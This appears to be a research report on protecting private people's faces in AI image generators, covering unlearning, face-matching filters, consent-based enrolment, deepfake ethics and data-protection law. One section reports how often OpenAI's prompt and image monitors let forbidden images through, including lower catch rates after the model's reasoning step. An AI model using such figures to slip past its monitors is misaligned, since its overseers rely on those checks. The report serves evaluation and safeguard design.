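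Unlearning starts with a request, and many of the people in this report would have no reason to make one. The model probably never learned the former coworker's face, so removing her name would only change which invented woman the model draws. The woman on the baker's leaflet would benefit more, but she doesn't know that the model has her face, and the face may not be linked to a name.

The runner could benefit if he gave the developer his name and any nicknames. Methods for generators that work from photographs need pictures of the person to be removed, and the PIU experiment used about ten per person on average. *IREU* (2026), which removes people from portrait generators by changing only the part that reads the input image, notes that earlier work typically used one image per person. So the schoolteacher would have to send her portrait to the developer of every such generator a pupil might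 use. None of these experiments covers the direct photo editing in ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok.

Removal requests also arrive one at a time, while most studies remove everyone at once. Lee and colleagues tested 12 requests in sequence, applying each to the model left by the previous removal. They removed art styles and objects, not faces. The first removal went well, but the model then quickly lost the ability to draw things nobody had asked to remove. After the twelfth, it no longer produced meaningful pictures.

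The researchers traced the collapse to the model's weights drifting further from the original with each removal. When they went back to the original model for every request and removed all the concepts so far together, the weights moved much less and the other concepts were better preserved. But each request then takes more work than the last, so 12 requests require 78 removals (1 + 2 + … + 12) instead of 12. Lee and colleagues also found that limiting the drift, and steering each change away from closely related concepts, prevented much of the damage.

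Removing faces takes a manageable amount of computing time. At MACE's rate of about 17 seconds per person, redoing all the earlier removals with each of 100 successive requests would take about a day on one processor. Damage to the model is a bigger constraint. The comparison in *SPEED* showed that other people became harder to recognize even when all 100 removals were done together.

### Faces that come back

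Developers and users often train a finished model further to improve it or add a style. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues tested whether this undoes the removal of a person. They removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of seven methods, then continued training on pictures of other celebrities, without trying to choose pictures that would bring the removed ones back.

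The GIPHY detector recognized the removed people in 14% of ESD's pictures before the extra training and in 95% afterwards. For MACE, the share rose from 4% to 39%, and for EraseDiff, another fine-tuning method, from 0% to 69%. For UCE, it rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is more stable because it redirects the name directly in the cross-attention weights, without fine-tuning. That stability might be of little use if the model had also lost most other faces, as it did in the *SPEED* comparison. However, Suriyakumar's team reports focusing on settings that kept the models useful, so the two studies may have used UCE differently.

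Their mathematical analysis of a much simpler model suggests why faces return. If further training moves the weights in any direction that overlaps with those the removal suppressed, some of the removed ability comes back. Faces have so much in common that training on one set of people is likely to restore some of the model's ability to render others who were removed.

The finding matters most for models that anyone can download. A developer might publish a version that can no longer draw the runner, and a hobbyist who trains it on unrelated portraits could restore that ability without intending to or noticing. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer or the hobbyist would then be responsible.

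A developer also can't recall copies of the original model. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model in most of these experiments, has been on users' own computers since 2022, and anyone who wants to draw a removed person can keep using it after an edited version is published. Unlearning can take full effect only where a company runs the sole copy and replaces it for everyone at once, so it suits a hosted generator much better than an open one.

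### Has the model forgotten, or does it only ignore the name?

After training on pictures of other celebrities, the ESD model could draw nearly all of the 100 removed people again. Those pictures can't have taught it what the removed people looked like, so most of what it had learned about their faces must still have been in the weights after removal.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways to remove a concept from a model. In avoidance, the model still contains the concept, but the name no longer leads to it. In destruction, the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept from any input. To tell the two apart, they gave edited models cues other than the concept's name, testing ten objects and three art styles.

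With UCE, the name alone produced the removed concept in about 4% of pictures, but a substitute input produced it in 71%. The most destructive methods kept the second figure to about 6%, but they drew unrelated concepts recognizably in only about 52% of pictures, compared with 75% for UCE. Some methods passed one kind of test but failed another, so passing a single test doesn't prove that a concept is gone.

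Avoidance may be enough for the runner if the danger is a stranger typing his name into a hosted service. A model that reliably draws somebody else protects him there, even if his face is still in the weights. It protects him much less if people can download it, because they can then train it further or use other inputs.

The distinction fits generators like Arc2Face poorly, because they can draw a face without having stored it. When PIU redirects a person, it mainly adds an exception for a small region of possible faces. This is closer to blocking that person than to forgetting them, and it lasts only as long as the exception survives later training.

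The surest way to check a removal would be to compare the edited model with one retrained without the person's pictures, but unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining. Testers can instead prompt the edited model with the person's name, its variants and other cues, then repeat the tests after ordinary further training. Software can recognize celebrities in the resulting images, but for a private individual, testers would need reference photographs and, ideally, people who know the person.

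Alper and colleagues' test, which measures how much the faces for one name vary, could help when no photograph is available. If the anchor is "a man", the runner's name should produce varied faces, as an unknown name does. If the anchor is a particular person, the name would keep producing similar faces, and the test could wrongly suggest that the model can still produce the runner's face.

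## Can a system recognize and block private faces in its output?

A company that runs its own image generator can check each picture before the user sees it, without changing the model. Because the check uses only the finished picture, it could in principle catch a likeness whether it came from a name in the prompt, an uploaded photo or chance. But software recognizes a face by comparing it with one it already has, so the company would have to keep a record of the schoolteacher's face to stop strangers from generating pictures of her.

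### How face matching works

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition programs, describes how these programs work. The program finds each face in a picture, aligns it and converts it into an embedding. It then compares that embedding with every one in the gallery, the stored set of faces, and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches the threshold the operator has chosen, the program reports a match. An image service would block a picture that produced a match and deliver any other picture to the user.

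NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that each gallery record combines an embedding with other information, which may include a name. A blocking system wouldn't need the names, because it only has to detect that a face matches someone on the list. But the embeddings are sensitive even without names. Generators such as Arc2Face can draw a person from the embedding alone, so someone who stole the gallery could generate likenesses of the people it was meant to protect.

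Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false matches. In an example from Grother, the three best scores in a search are 43.1, 42.8 and 16.26. A threshold of 45 returns nothing, and a threshold of 42 returns two candidates. A detective can look at both candidates and reject them, but an image service handling millions of requests has to act on the score alone, so it needs a threshold at which false matches are rare.

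### The arithmetic of a gallery

Let $f$ be the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that the program wrongly calls a match. The chance that an invented face fails to match one particular person in the gallery is $1-f$. With $N$ people in the gallery, the chance that it matches none of them is $(1-f)^N$, so the chance of at least one false match is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^N$$

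When $Nf$ is much smaller than 1, this is close to $Nf$, so a gallery with ten times as many people produces about ten times as many false alarms. The table gives the share of invented faces that a system would wrongly flag.

| People in the gallery | $f$ = 1 in 33,000 | $f$ = 1 in a million | $f$ = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5% | 0.05% | 0.00005% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
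| 1 million | 100% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 100% | 99.995% | 1.0% |

Grother applies the same formula to a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms, which the staff can handle. At the same rate, an image service that draws a million faces a day and has enrolled 10,000 private people would wrongly block about 10,000 pictures daily. If another 100 pictures really did show an enrolled person, and the system caught them all, 99% of its blocks would still be mistakes.

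As the gallery grows, the operator can raise the match threshold to limit false alarms, but each increase lets more true likenesses through. With 10 million people enrolled, keeping false alarms to one face in 1,000 would require a false match rate of one in 10 billion.

### What current programs achieve

NIST's test of one-to-one comparisons uses a default false match rate of one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a program ranked 112th of more than 350 entries on border photographs missed 1.08% of true matches at that setting. Programs built for searching do better. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC, with false alarms in one of every 1,000 searches, each covering a whole gallery.

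The formula would make such a result very hard to reach with a large gallery, but it doesn't describe every program. According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, most programs search by making $N$ separate comparisons, and the formula fits those. A significant minority work differently, and some adjust their scores so that gallery size doesn't affect false alarms. So the bottom row of the table shows a problem for simple systems with a fixed threshold, but it doesn't rule out a gallery of millions.

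Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people, then searched for it with ten face recognition programs, using photographs of himself from other years. Seven of the photographs, including one in full profile, returned the portrait as the top result with a high score, but at least one failed.

All of these figures come from photographs of real people, but a generated likeness is only an approximation. Alper and colleagues generated recognizable pictures of Casey Wilson that scored only a little above 0.37 on average, while the boundary between the same person and different people in Cancino Estrada and colleagues' photographs was around 0.4. The two studies' scales may not match exactly, but a threshold strict enough for a large gallery would probably let pictures like Wilson's through, even though her friends would recognize her in them.

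Small and turned faces can also cause false matches. Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a stranger, and that turning the head raises both false matches and misses. A passer-by in the background of a generated street scene could therefore trigger a block. The service could ignore faces below a certain size, but it would then miss some real likenesses.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

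False matches happen even between excellent photographs, mainly because some people look alike. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* adds that a program can give higher scores to all pairs within one group, for instance when its training data included few people from that group. An operator normally sets one threshold for everybody, so a group with higher scores gets more false matches.

Grother illustrates the range with a 2023 program set to a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. The actual rate was about 1 in 16,000 for pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. If a gallery held 100 people from the same group as the person in a generated picture, then by the formula the system would wrongly flag 0.6% of pictures of young Polish men and 75% of pictures of older Nigerian women.

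False alarm rates also depend on who is in the gallery. NIST's slides describe searches of a gallery of about 350,000 people born in four regions of the world. One program raised false alarms for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women, and for West African women about 19 times as often. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches are rare and stay within a group, the program's false alarm rate per woman enrolled was about 60 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 50 times as high for West African women. West African women had a much lower overall alarm rate than East Asian women mostly because fewer of them were in the gallery.

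If many women from one community enrolled in a service that protects private people, the service would refuse more pictures of women there who had not enrolled, because it would falsely match them with women who had. Choosing a better program helps, since the differences between groups vary widely by developer. Grother notes that some Chinese programs have low false match rates on Chinese faces.

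Age affects misses more than false matches. A 2024 program from Clearview AI searched a gallery of 1.6 million people using photographs taken ten years after those in the gallery. It failed to find 15.5% of the girls and 22.3% of the boys who were young teenagers in their gallery photographs. A child's record would need regular updating, which means repeatedly collecting new images of the child's face.

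### Whose faces would go into the gallery?

A developer that tried to protect everyone in its training data would have to check each generated face against every face in that data. If about 16% of the images in a collection the size of CommonPool show a face, that is roughly 2 billion images. Even with a false match rate of one in a billion, the system would wrongly flag about 86% of invented faces. The developer would also have to build a face database of people who never agreed to be in it.

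A smaller gallery makes more sense for unrequested reproduction, which is how the baker's leaflet could show a real woman. Models mostly copy photographs that recur many times in their training data, and a near copy should score far higher than a loose resemblance. The developer could therefore index only the most repeated photographs and set a very strict threshold. If each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* contained one face, a false match rate of one in a billion per comparison would flag only 0.035% of invented faces. The filter would miss an image that combined one person's tattoo with another's hair. It would also store embeddings of shop models without their consent, but it could protect the woman on the leaflet without her having to find out about it first.

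Famous people are the easiest to protect this way. The GIPHY detector covers about 2,300 faces. If each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a gallery of that size would wrongly flag 0.23% of invented faces. Photographs of celebrities are plentiful, and a company reveals little by storing another. These advantages don't extend to private people such as schoolteachers, and the service might refuse to edit a private person's own holiday pictures because they resemble an actor.

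### Enrolment by consent

YouTube has a tool that searches for the faces of people who ask it to. It launched in October 2025 only for creators in the site's partner programme, according to TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool*. In March 2026 YouTube added a pilot for politicians and journalists, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). It has since begun admitting all creators over 18, according to Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes*.

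A creator enrols by supplying a government ID and a short selfie video. YouTube builds face templates from that video and from the creator's own uploads, then scans each newly uploaded video once. The scan covers every face in the video, including children's, but YouTube says it immediately discards the data for anyone who hasn't enrolled. It keeps an enrolled creator's template, selfie video and legal name for up to three years after their last sign-in, unless they withdraw sooner.

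When YouTube's likeness detection tool finds a match, the creator reviews the video and decides whether to request removal. According to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators*, YouTube then considers factors such as whether the video is realistic or labeled as AI, and whether viewers could uniquely identify the person. YouTube makes exceptions for parody and satire. The tool also flags genuine footage, such as clips that other channels have reposted, and creators can't remove that footage under the privacy rules.

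This design handles false matches much better than an output filter would, because the person it protects also checks the matches. If YouTube's software mistakes a stranger for the creator, the creator dismisses the alert and the stranger never hears about it. An output filter that made the same mistake would block the stranger's picture, and the stranger wouldn't know why.

The drawback is that creators must upload a selfie video and government ID for YouTube to protect their faces, according to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026). TechRadar reports that the ID requirement was unpopular with creators. But without it, a stalker could enrol the teacher's portrait as his own and receive a list of new videos in which she appears.

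YouTube's tool would be of limited use to most of the private people in these examples. The teacher would need a YouTube channel, and her pupils are too young to enrol. The tool also finds only videos already on YouTube, so it can't stop anyone from generating a likeness or sharing it elsewhere.

In OpenAI's video app, Sora, people enrolled for a different purpose, to let others depict them. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reports that Sora 2, released in September 2025, let users make "cameos" of themselves and their friends. By March 2026, OpenAI called these cameos "characters". According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, users could choose who had access to their character, revoke that access, and review or delete the resulting videos. OpenAI also restricted major changes to a person's appearance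 and embarrassing uses.

Sora had a weaker rule for ordinary photographs. Anyone uploading a picture of a person had to declare that the person had consented, and the service applied stricter checks to videos made from these pictures, especially if they showed children. The declaration would not stop a pupil from falsely claiming that the teacher had consented.

Enrolment also doesn't help people who have died. OpenAI temporarily blocked Martin Luther King Jr.'s likeness after users made what it called "disrespectful depictions" of him, but a private person who has died is unlikely to get the same attention.

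OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026 and plans to end developer access on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. It says it will permanently delete users' data after any final export period. People who give a company their facial data for protection therefore also depend on how it handles that data when the product closes.

### Comparing the output with the uploaded photograph

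A service could avoid keeping a gallery by comparing each generated face only with the photograph the user uploaded. The formula then has $N = 1$, so the chance of a false match is $f$, and the service can delete both embeddings within seconds. If the faces match, the service can treat the picture as showing the uploaded person and apply stricter rules, for example against nudity or the prison cell.

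The comparison can't show whether that person agreed. A service could ask for a live selfie and allow edits only when the user is the person in the photograph. That would stop the pupil, but it would also stop the woman restoring her grandparents' wedding picture, and it would not stop a determined impostor. Grother warns that images of faces are easy to obtain from social media, weddings and company websites, and easy to replay to a camera.

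### Judging the request instead of the face

OpenAI's image generator relies on checks that don't require identifying anyone. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes a language model that reviews each request before generation starts. A second model, trained to reason about the company's rules, then examines the prompt, any uploaded picture and the finished image. The service also analyses uploads together with their prompts to catch malicious edits. The system card doesn't mention a database of faces to compare images against.

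This approach can protect the teacher without a record of her face. A request to put a photographed woman in a cell gives a monitor grounds to refuse, whoever she is. A request for a flattering picture of her at a barbecue she never attended gives no such grounds, and there is no reason at all to refuse the baker's request for a smiling woman with a loaf.

OpenAI tested the system on prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. The table shows the share of prompts for which the user would have received a forbidden image. "Flare" is the second of the two models in Images 2.5.

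| Prompts | Images 2.5, main model | Images 2.5, Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Other, including real people | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

The newer models did better overall, but OpenAI notes that none of the differences on this measure is statistically significant. Some of the differences rest on very few images. For example, the percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with one, two and four of 193 prompts leading to a forbidden image.

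OpenAI doesn't report a separate figure for private likenesses because it counts pictures of real people in its "other" category. The percentages for that category are consistent with about 914 prompts, 15 of which got a forbidden image past the main model's checks, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how many of the 15 showed a real person. Even a separate figure for real people within "other" would leave out some of the worst cases, because a sexual image of the teacher would presumably be counted under "sexual" and a bullying one under "abuse".

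OpenAI's *System Card* for Images 2.0 (2026) reports what share of forbidden images each check caught. In standard mode, the test produced 685 forbidden images. The prompt check caught 77.2% of them, the image check caught 87.3%, and the two together caught 96.1%, leaving 27. In thinking mode, the model reasons before drawing and turns many bad requests into harmless ones. Of the forbidden images that remained, the prompt check caught only 47.8%, and the two checks together caught 87.5%. The images that remain after the model's reasoning may be harder to spot from the words of the request.

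Those 27 images were 0.9% of the 3,112 in the April test, but OpenAI's September figure for the same model is 1.64%. The test or the grading presumably changed, so neither rate is a good measure of how often ordinary users get forbidden images. OpenAI warns that its test prompts are not typical of real use and that its automatic labels may contain errors.

Google's block on image searches for people and X's ban on editing real people into revealing clothing also don't require identifying the person. Reuters' tests of Grok suggest that such a rule can fail even when it is clear. OpenAI's figures at least give outsiders a baseline for comparing later versions.

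### What blocking costs

Many of the pictures that a gallery wrongly blocks are family pictures, because they often contain many faces. With 10,000 people enrolled and a false match rate of one in a million, each face has a 1% chance of a false match. A wedding photograph with 20 guests then has an 18% chance of triggering a refusal. Trying again with the same photograph would probably lead to another refusal, because the embeddings of the guests' faces would hardly change.

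Relatives are a particular problem. Grother shows that identical twins score like a single person, and that about 0.7% of people in the United States have an identical twin. If one twin enrolled, the service would refuse to edit the other's selfies too. It would also refuse a daughter's request for pictures of the enrolled twin for a birthday card, unless the enrolled twin could grant exceptions, as Sora's users could.

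A gallery also reveals some information each time it blocks a picture. A former partner could upload a photograph of a woman, ask for something harmless and learn from the refusal that she had enrolled. The service could hide this by giving the same vague message for every refusal, but then people refused by mistake would not know what to appeal.

Checking requests avoids the risks of storing faces, but it also blocks some harmless requests. OpenAI's system card reports how many forbidden images got through but not how often the checks did this, so nobody outside the company can tell how many restored photographs or birthday cards users lost. A stricter monitor would improve every figure in the table above but refuse more harmless requests.

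All these safeguards run on the company's computers. A developer can quickly add or tighten a check on a hosted service, but it can't add one to a copy of Stable Diffusion on someone else's computer.

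## When is it wrong to depict a private person without consent, and what does the law say?

A safeguard needs a defensible rule about which likenesses to block. Hardly anyone would defend a fake nude of a neighbour or forbid a birthday card showing one's own mother on the moon. The disputed cases lie in between: a believable picture of the schoolteacher at a barbecue, a sexual image that its maker never shows anyone, and the real face on the baker's leaflet.

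### What the depicted person can object to

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, privacy depends on where information goes, not on whether it is secret. Each setting has norms about who may share what information, about whom, with whom and on what terms. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness on the understanding that the doctor won't tell the patient's employer.

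The teacher's school put her portrait online so parents would know who teaches their children. A company that copies it for training, or a pupil who uploads it to a generator, changes its audience and purpose. Under the theory, this change makes "it was already public" a weak defence, and Canada's privacy commissioner reasoned similarly about Grok.

The best reply is that norms change. Search engines also copy school websites, and most people have come to accept it. Nissenbaum's theory allows for such changes, since a new flow of information can be legitimate if it serves the setting's values better than the old one. A developer could add that a model passes on nothing about the teacher if it has learned nothing recognizable about her. That argument is good for her single portrait but weak for the amateur runner, whose face the model may have learned, and it doesn't excuse the pupil, who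 supplies the teacher's face directly.

A false picture raises a further problem because it shows something that never happened. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter (2021) argues that people have a right to "digital self-representation". The argument starts from Kant's principle that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. But that principle covers any use of a person against their will, so it doesn't explain why faces matter so much. De Ruiter adds that people recognize one another, and partly understand themselves, through their faces and voices. One woman who found her face in a fake sexual video described wanting to say "That's not me!"

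This right covers only realistic material to which the person would object, and it doesn't let people dictate how others portray them. De Ruiter also considers whether the picture deceives viewers and what its maker intended. A fake can be wrong even if the person consents. For example, a politician might secretly agree to a clearly labelled fake in which he insults a minority, hoping to win votes by raising ethnic tension.

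By these tests, the pupil's picture of the teacher in a cell is wrong if it looks real. The barbecue picture is harder to judge because the answer depends on her wishes, and the service can't ask her. De Ruiter's standard of "known, foreseeable, or probable disapproval" helps in clear cases but not in the many between them. It also fits the baker's leaflet poorly, since nobody set out to portray the woman, though she might well object to advertising bread.

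Private people also have fewer ways to answer a false picture. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court made defamation cases easier to win for private individuals than for public figures, partly because public figures can usually reach the press to correct a falsehood. Celebrities can also put pressure on a company, with help from agents that most private people don't have. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that the actor Bryan Cranston complained after users made Sora videos of him. OpenAI then issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies on protecting likenesses.

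A private person can deny a fake picture more easily than a celebrity can, because her audience is smaller. A teacher can speak to her colleagues and her pupils' parents, whereas a film star can't reach everyone who saw a clip. But a denial helps only if the victim knows about the picture and the harm comes from people believing it, so it does little about a sexual image that everybody knows is fake.

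### The case for depicting people freely

People have long drawn one another without permission, and a strict consent rule would let the target of a satire block it. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court denied damages to the preacher Jerry Falwell over a crude parody that no reasonable reader could have taken as fact.

However, the ruling depended on Falwell being a public figure, and mocking a neighbour does less for public debate than mocking a famous preacher. Generating an image with software may also differ from drawing one by hand. Kirkpatrick's *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) separates artistic depiction from "algorithmic simulation", which uses a person's biometric features as raw material. That distinction is hard to apply when a generator turns a photograph into a cartoon, because the result looks like a drawing but the software worked from the person's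 features. De Ruiter's emphasis on realism gives a clearer answer, since nobody would take the cartoon for a record of something that happened.

Another argument is that most personal uses harm nobody, which is probably true of restored wedding photographs and birthday cards. But no number of harmless uses makes up for the harm to a woman whose neighbours have received a fake nude of her. The argument is a strong reason not to ban all edits of private faces, but a weak reason to allow every edit.

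Refusals also mainly affect ordinary users, because a determined abuser can run an open model at home, while a grandchild whose request is refused will probably give up. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Joanne Jang of OpenAI making the related point that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create.

An image model's refusal can prevent many images even when it can't stop the most determined user, because effort deters people. Tools for undressing people in photographs existed for years before Grok, but users flooded X with such pictures once Grok could make them from a one-sentence request.

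### Is the wrong in the making or the sharing?

Suppose a man generates a sexual picture of his former coworker and shows it to nobody. Kirkpatrick discusses a stricter version of this case by the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which the man can never share the picture and nobody else, including the woman, can ever learn that it exists. Öhman expects most people to think that the man still does something wrong. Yet most people don't condemn a private sexual fantasy, and under these conditions it is hard to say how the two differ. Öhman calls this the "pervert's dilemma".

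Öhman looks beyond the two people involved. Sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly depict women, and he argues that they belong to a social system that reduces women to sexual objects. Kirkpatrick accepts that this explains why many cases are so serious, but not why the act itself is wrong. Kirkpatrick argues that most people would still think a rich, white, heterosexual Western man had been wronged by a sexual deepfake of him.

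Kirkpatrick compares the maker of a deepfake to a trespasser, who wrongs a householder even if he damages nothing, because the householder has the authority to decide who comes in. People have a similar interest in deciding who does what with their likeness. A deepfake takes identifying data from a real person's photographs and makes a new object out of it, whereas a fantasy stays in someone's imagination. Benn's *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* also argues that the people depicted can object to the making of such images. Other philosophers, including Story and Jenkins, whom Kirkpatrick discusses, object to distribution because it tampers with a person's social identity.

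Kirkpatrick acknowledges an "intuition stalemate". For readers who already feel that the private picture is wrong, the authority argument explains why, but it may not persuade anyone else.

This argument fits the woman on the leaflet better than de Ruiter's does. Nobody tried to misrepresent her, but the model used her face as what Kirkpatrick calls a "generative resource". Her authority is still at stake even though the baker is innocent, so any blame lies with the developer. How much blame depends on whether the developer could reasonably have prevented the copy.

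A company doesn't need to solve the dilemma to decide what to block, because Öhman's guarantees never hold in practice. Unlike a fantasy, a generated picture is a file that other people can copy. That is a good reason to refuse requests for sexual pictures of real people, even if one thinks only sharing them is wrong. It is a much weaker reason to refuse the barbecue picture, because a leak would do little damage.

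### Three default rules

A service rarely knows what the person in a picture wants, so it needs a default. A *consent first* service refuses to render a likeness unless the person has agreed, an *opt-out* service allows it unless the person has objected, and a service *judging each use* decides by what the picture shows and what the user seems to want it for.

OpenAI has used all three approaches. Its DALL·E models blocked public figures. In March 2025, Jang announced that the company was "shifting from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach" aimed at preventing real-world harm. This meant judging each use and offering an opt-out list to anyone the models could depict. Sora's cameos relied on consent, and the October 2025 statement extended stronger protection to actors who had not enrolled.

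OpenAI's usage policies forbid using a person's likeness without consent only where it "could confuse authenticity". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated a week before the current usage policies took effect, are stricter about uploads. They bar ChatGPT users from using image and video inputs "to reproduce the likeness of any person without express consent". Users must also have all the necessary rights and may not use these inputs to help identify a person.

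Read literally, the stricter rule bars the woman from restoring her grandparents' wedding photograph, because the dead can't give express consent. De Ruiter suggests asking the next of kin about deepfakes of people who have died, which the woman could easily do. But none of OpenAI's checks establishes whether anyone agreed, so in practice the rule mostly makes the user responsible for getting consent.

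| Default | The runner, by name | The woman on the leaflet | The teacher's uploaded portrait | Family pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent first | Protects him from the start | Helps only if the developer asks her before training | Depends on the pupil's honesty | Blocks people who can't be asked |
| Opt-out | Protects him once he objects | She doesn't know that she should object | Requires a stored record of her face | Blocks few |
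| Judging each use | Stops abusive pictures of him | The request gives no reason to refuse | Stops the prison cell, probably not the barbecue | Blocks some by mistake |

A consent-first rule doesn't treat silence from someone who has never heard of a model as agreement. Requiring proof of consent for sexual images would affect families very little, but requiring it for every edit would remove most of what they use the feature for. An opt-out rule works best for people who know that a model can draw them, and few private people do. Judging each use protects people who have done nothing to protect themselves, but it leaves the decision to a company that gains from popular features.

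### What the law covers

Most laws apply to one or two stages on the path from a training photograph to a published picture. The table sorts the main laws by stage.

| Law | Training | Generation | Publication | Protects people who aren't famous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes | Yes, for companies | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois biometric law | If the company scans faces | If the company scans faces | Only if it discloses face scans | Yes |
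| US state publicity rights | Not directly | Rarely | Yes, mainly in advertising | In New York and California, yes |
| US Take It Down Act | No | No | Yes, for intimate images | Yes |
| Denmark's 2025 proposal | No | No | Yes, for realistic imitations | Yes |
| EU ban on "nudification" tools | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### Does a model hold personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes the teacher's portrait. If a model trained on such portraits also contains personal data, a company needs a legal basis to run the model as well as to train it.

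The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous after Ireland asked it to. It concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that this depends on the model. Such a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract that data or obtain it through prompts, "intentionally or not". Regulators have to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

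Stable Diffusion 1.4 would probably fail this test, since typing Ann Graham Lotz's name produces her portrait. The words "intentionally or not" also cover the baker, who obtained a real woman's face by accident. The EDPB considers that a model designed to reproduce a particular person is never anonymous, and gives the example of a model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic their voice. A model fine-tuned on 20 photographs of the former coworker is the visual equivalent.

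The EDPB adds that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate, because the model infers it statistically. New pictures of the runner could therefore be personal data even though they copy no photograph. It is less clear whether an invented face is personal data when a model attaches it to a real landlord's name.

The opinion guides regulators but doesn't decide individual cases. Finding that a model holds one person's data also doesn't show that it holds everyone's. Lotz's portrait may bring Stable Diffusion under the GDPR, but the teacher would still have trouble showing that the model contains any of her own data.

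Developers who scrape pictures usually rely on the legal ground of *legitimate interest*, which has three conditions. The developer's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same end. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest. Regulators can consider whether these people would reasonably expect the use, including whether they know that their pictures are online.

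For private faces, the most important question may be what training data an image generator needs. A developer can argue that it needs clear faces to learn to draw people, but it is harder to argue that it needs private people's names in the captions.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still holds personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes later use unlawful. Another company should check how the developer built the model before deploying it. But if the developer makes the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier breach shouldn't affect later use. Developers therefore have a reason to remove memorized faces, but they have to prove that the faces are gone.

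### "Publicly available" pictures

Several US state privacy laws exempt "publicly available" information. Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should rethink this exemption because it lets developers build AI on indiscriminate scraping. The exemption can leave people unprotected even when somebody else published their picture without telling them. California's privacy law makes a useful exception for biometric information that a business collects without a person's knowledge, which doesn't count as publicly available.

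The GDPR has no general exemption for public data. Its rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about religion, health or sexual orientation, and a company can't assume that people have waived those protections just because the data is online. The EDPB cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate the sensitive items when it collects them, the stricter rules cover the whole set. That could matter for collections such as CommonPool, where some captions link a full name and a face to a religion.

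### Copyright protects the photographer

Courts have asked a similar question about copyright. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) compares two European rulings from November 2025. A Munich court found that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics, while England's High Court found that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI companies in such cases, but he and Cooper call the likely result unsatisfying as policy.

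If the law treats a publicly downloadable model as containing a copy of a picture, each download makes another copy, even if nobody ever generates the picture.

Their test matches image memorization fairly well, since the Lotz portrait is easy to extract, unlike most photographs. But copyright usually belongs to the photographer, so it gives the person in the picture no claim unless she took it herself. It also doesn't protect a face. A new picture of the runner in a prison cell copies no photograph, yet it matters far more to him than a copy of his finish-line portrait. Data protection law suits identity memorization better because it protects the person to whom the information relates.

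### Erasure and biometric rules

The GDPR lets people demand that a company erase their personal data in some circumstances, for instance when the company had no lawful ground to use it. Removing a picture from a dataset is fairly simple once someone has found it. Removing a face from a trained model is harder, because the person would have to show that the model contains it, and editing the model to ignore their name might not satisfy the request.

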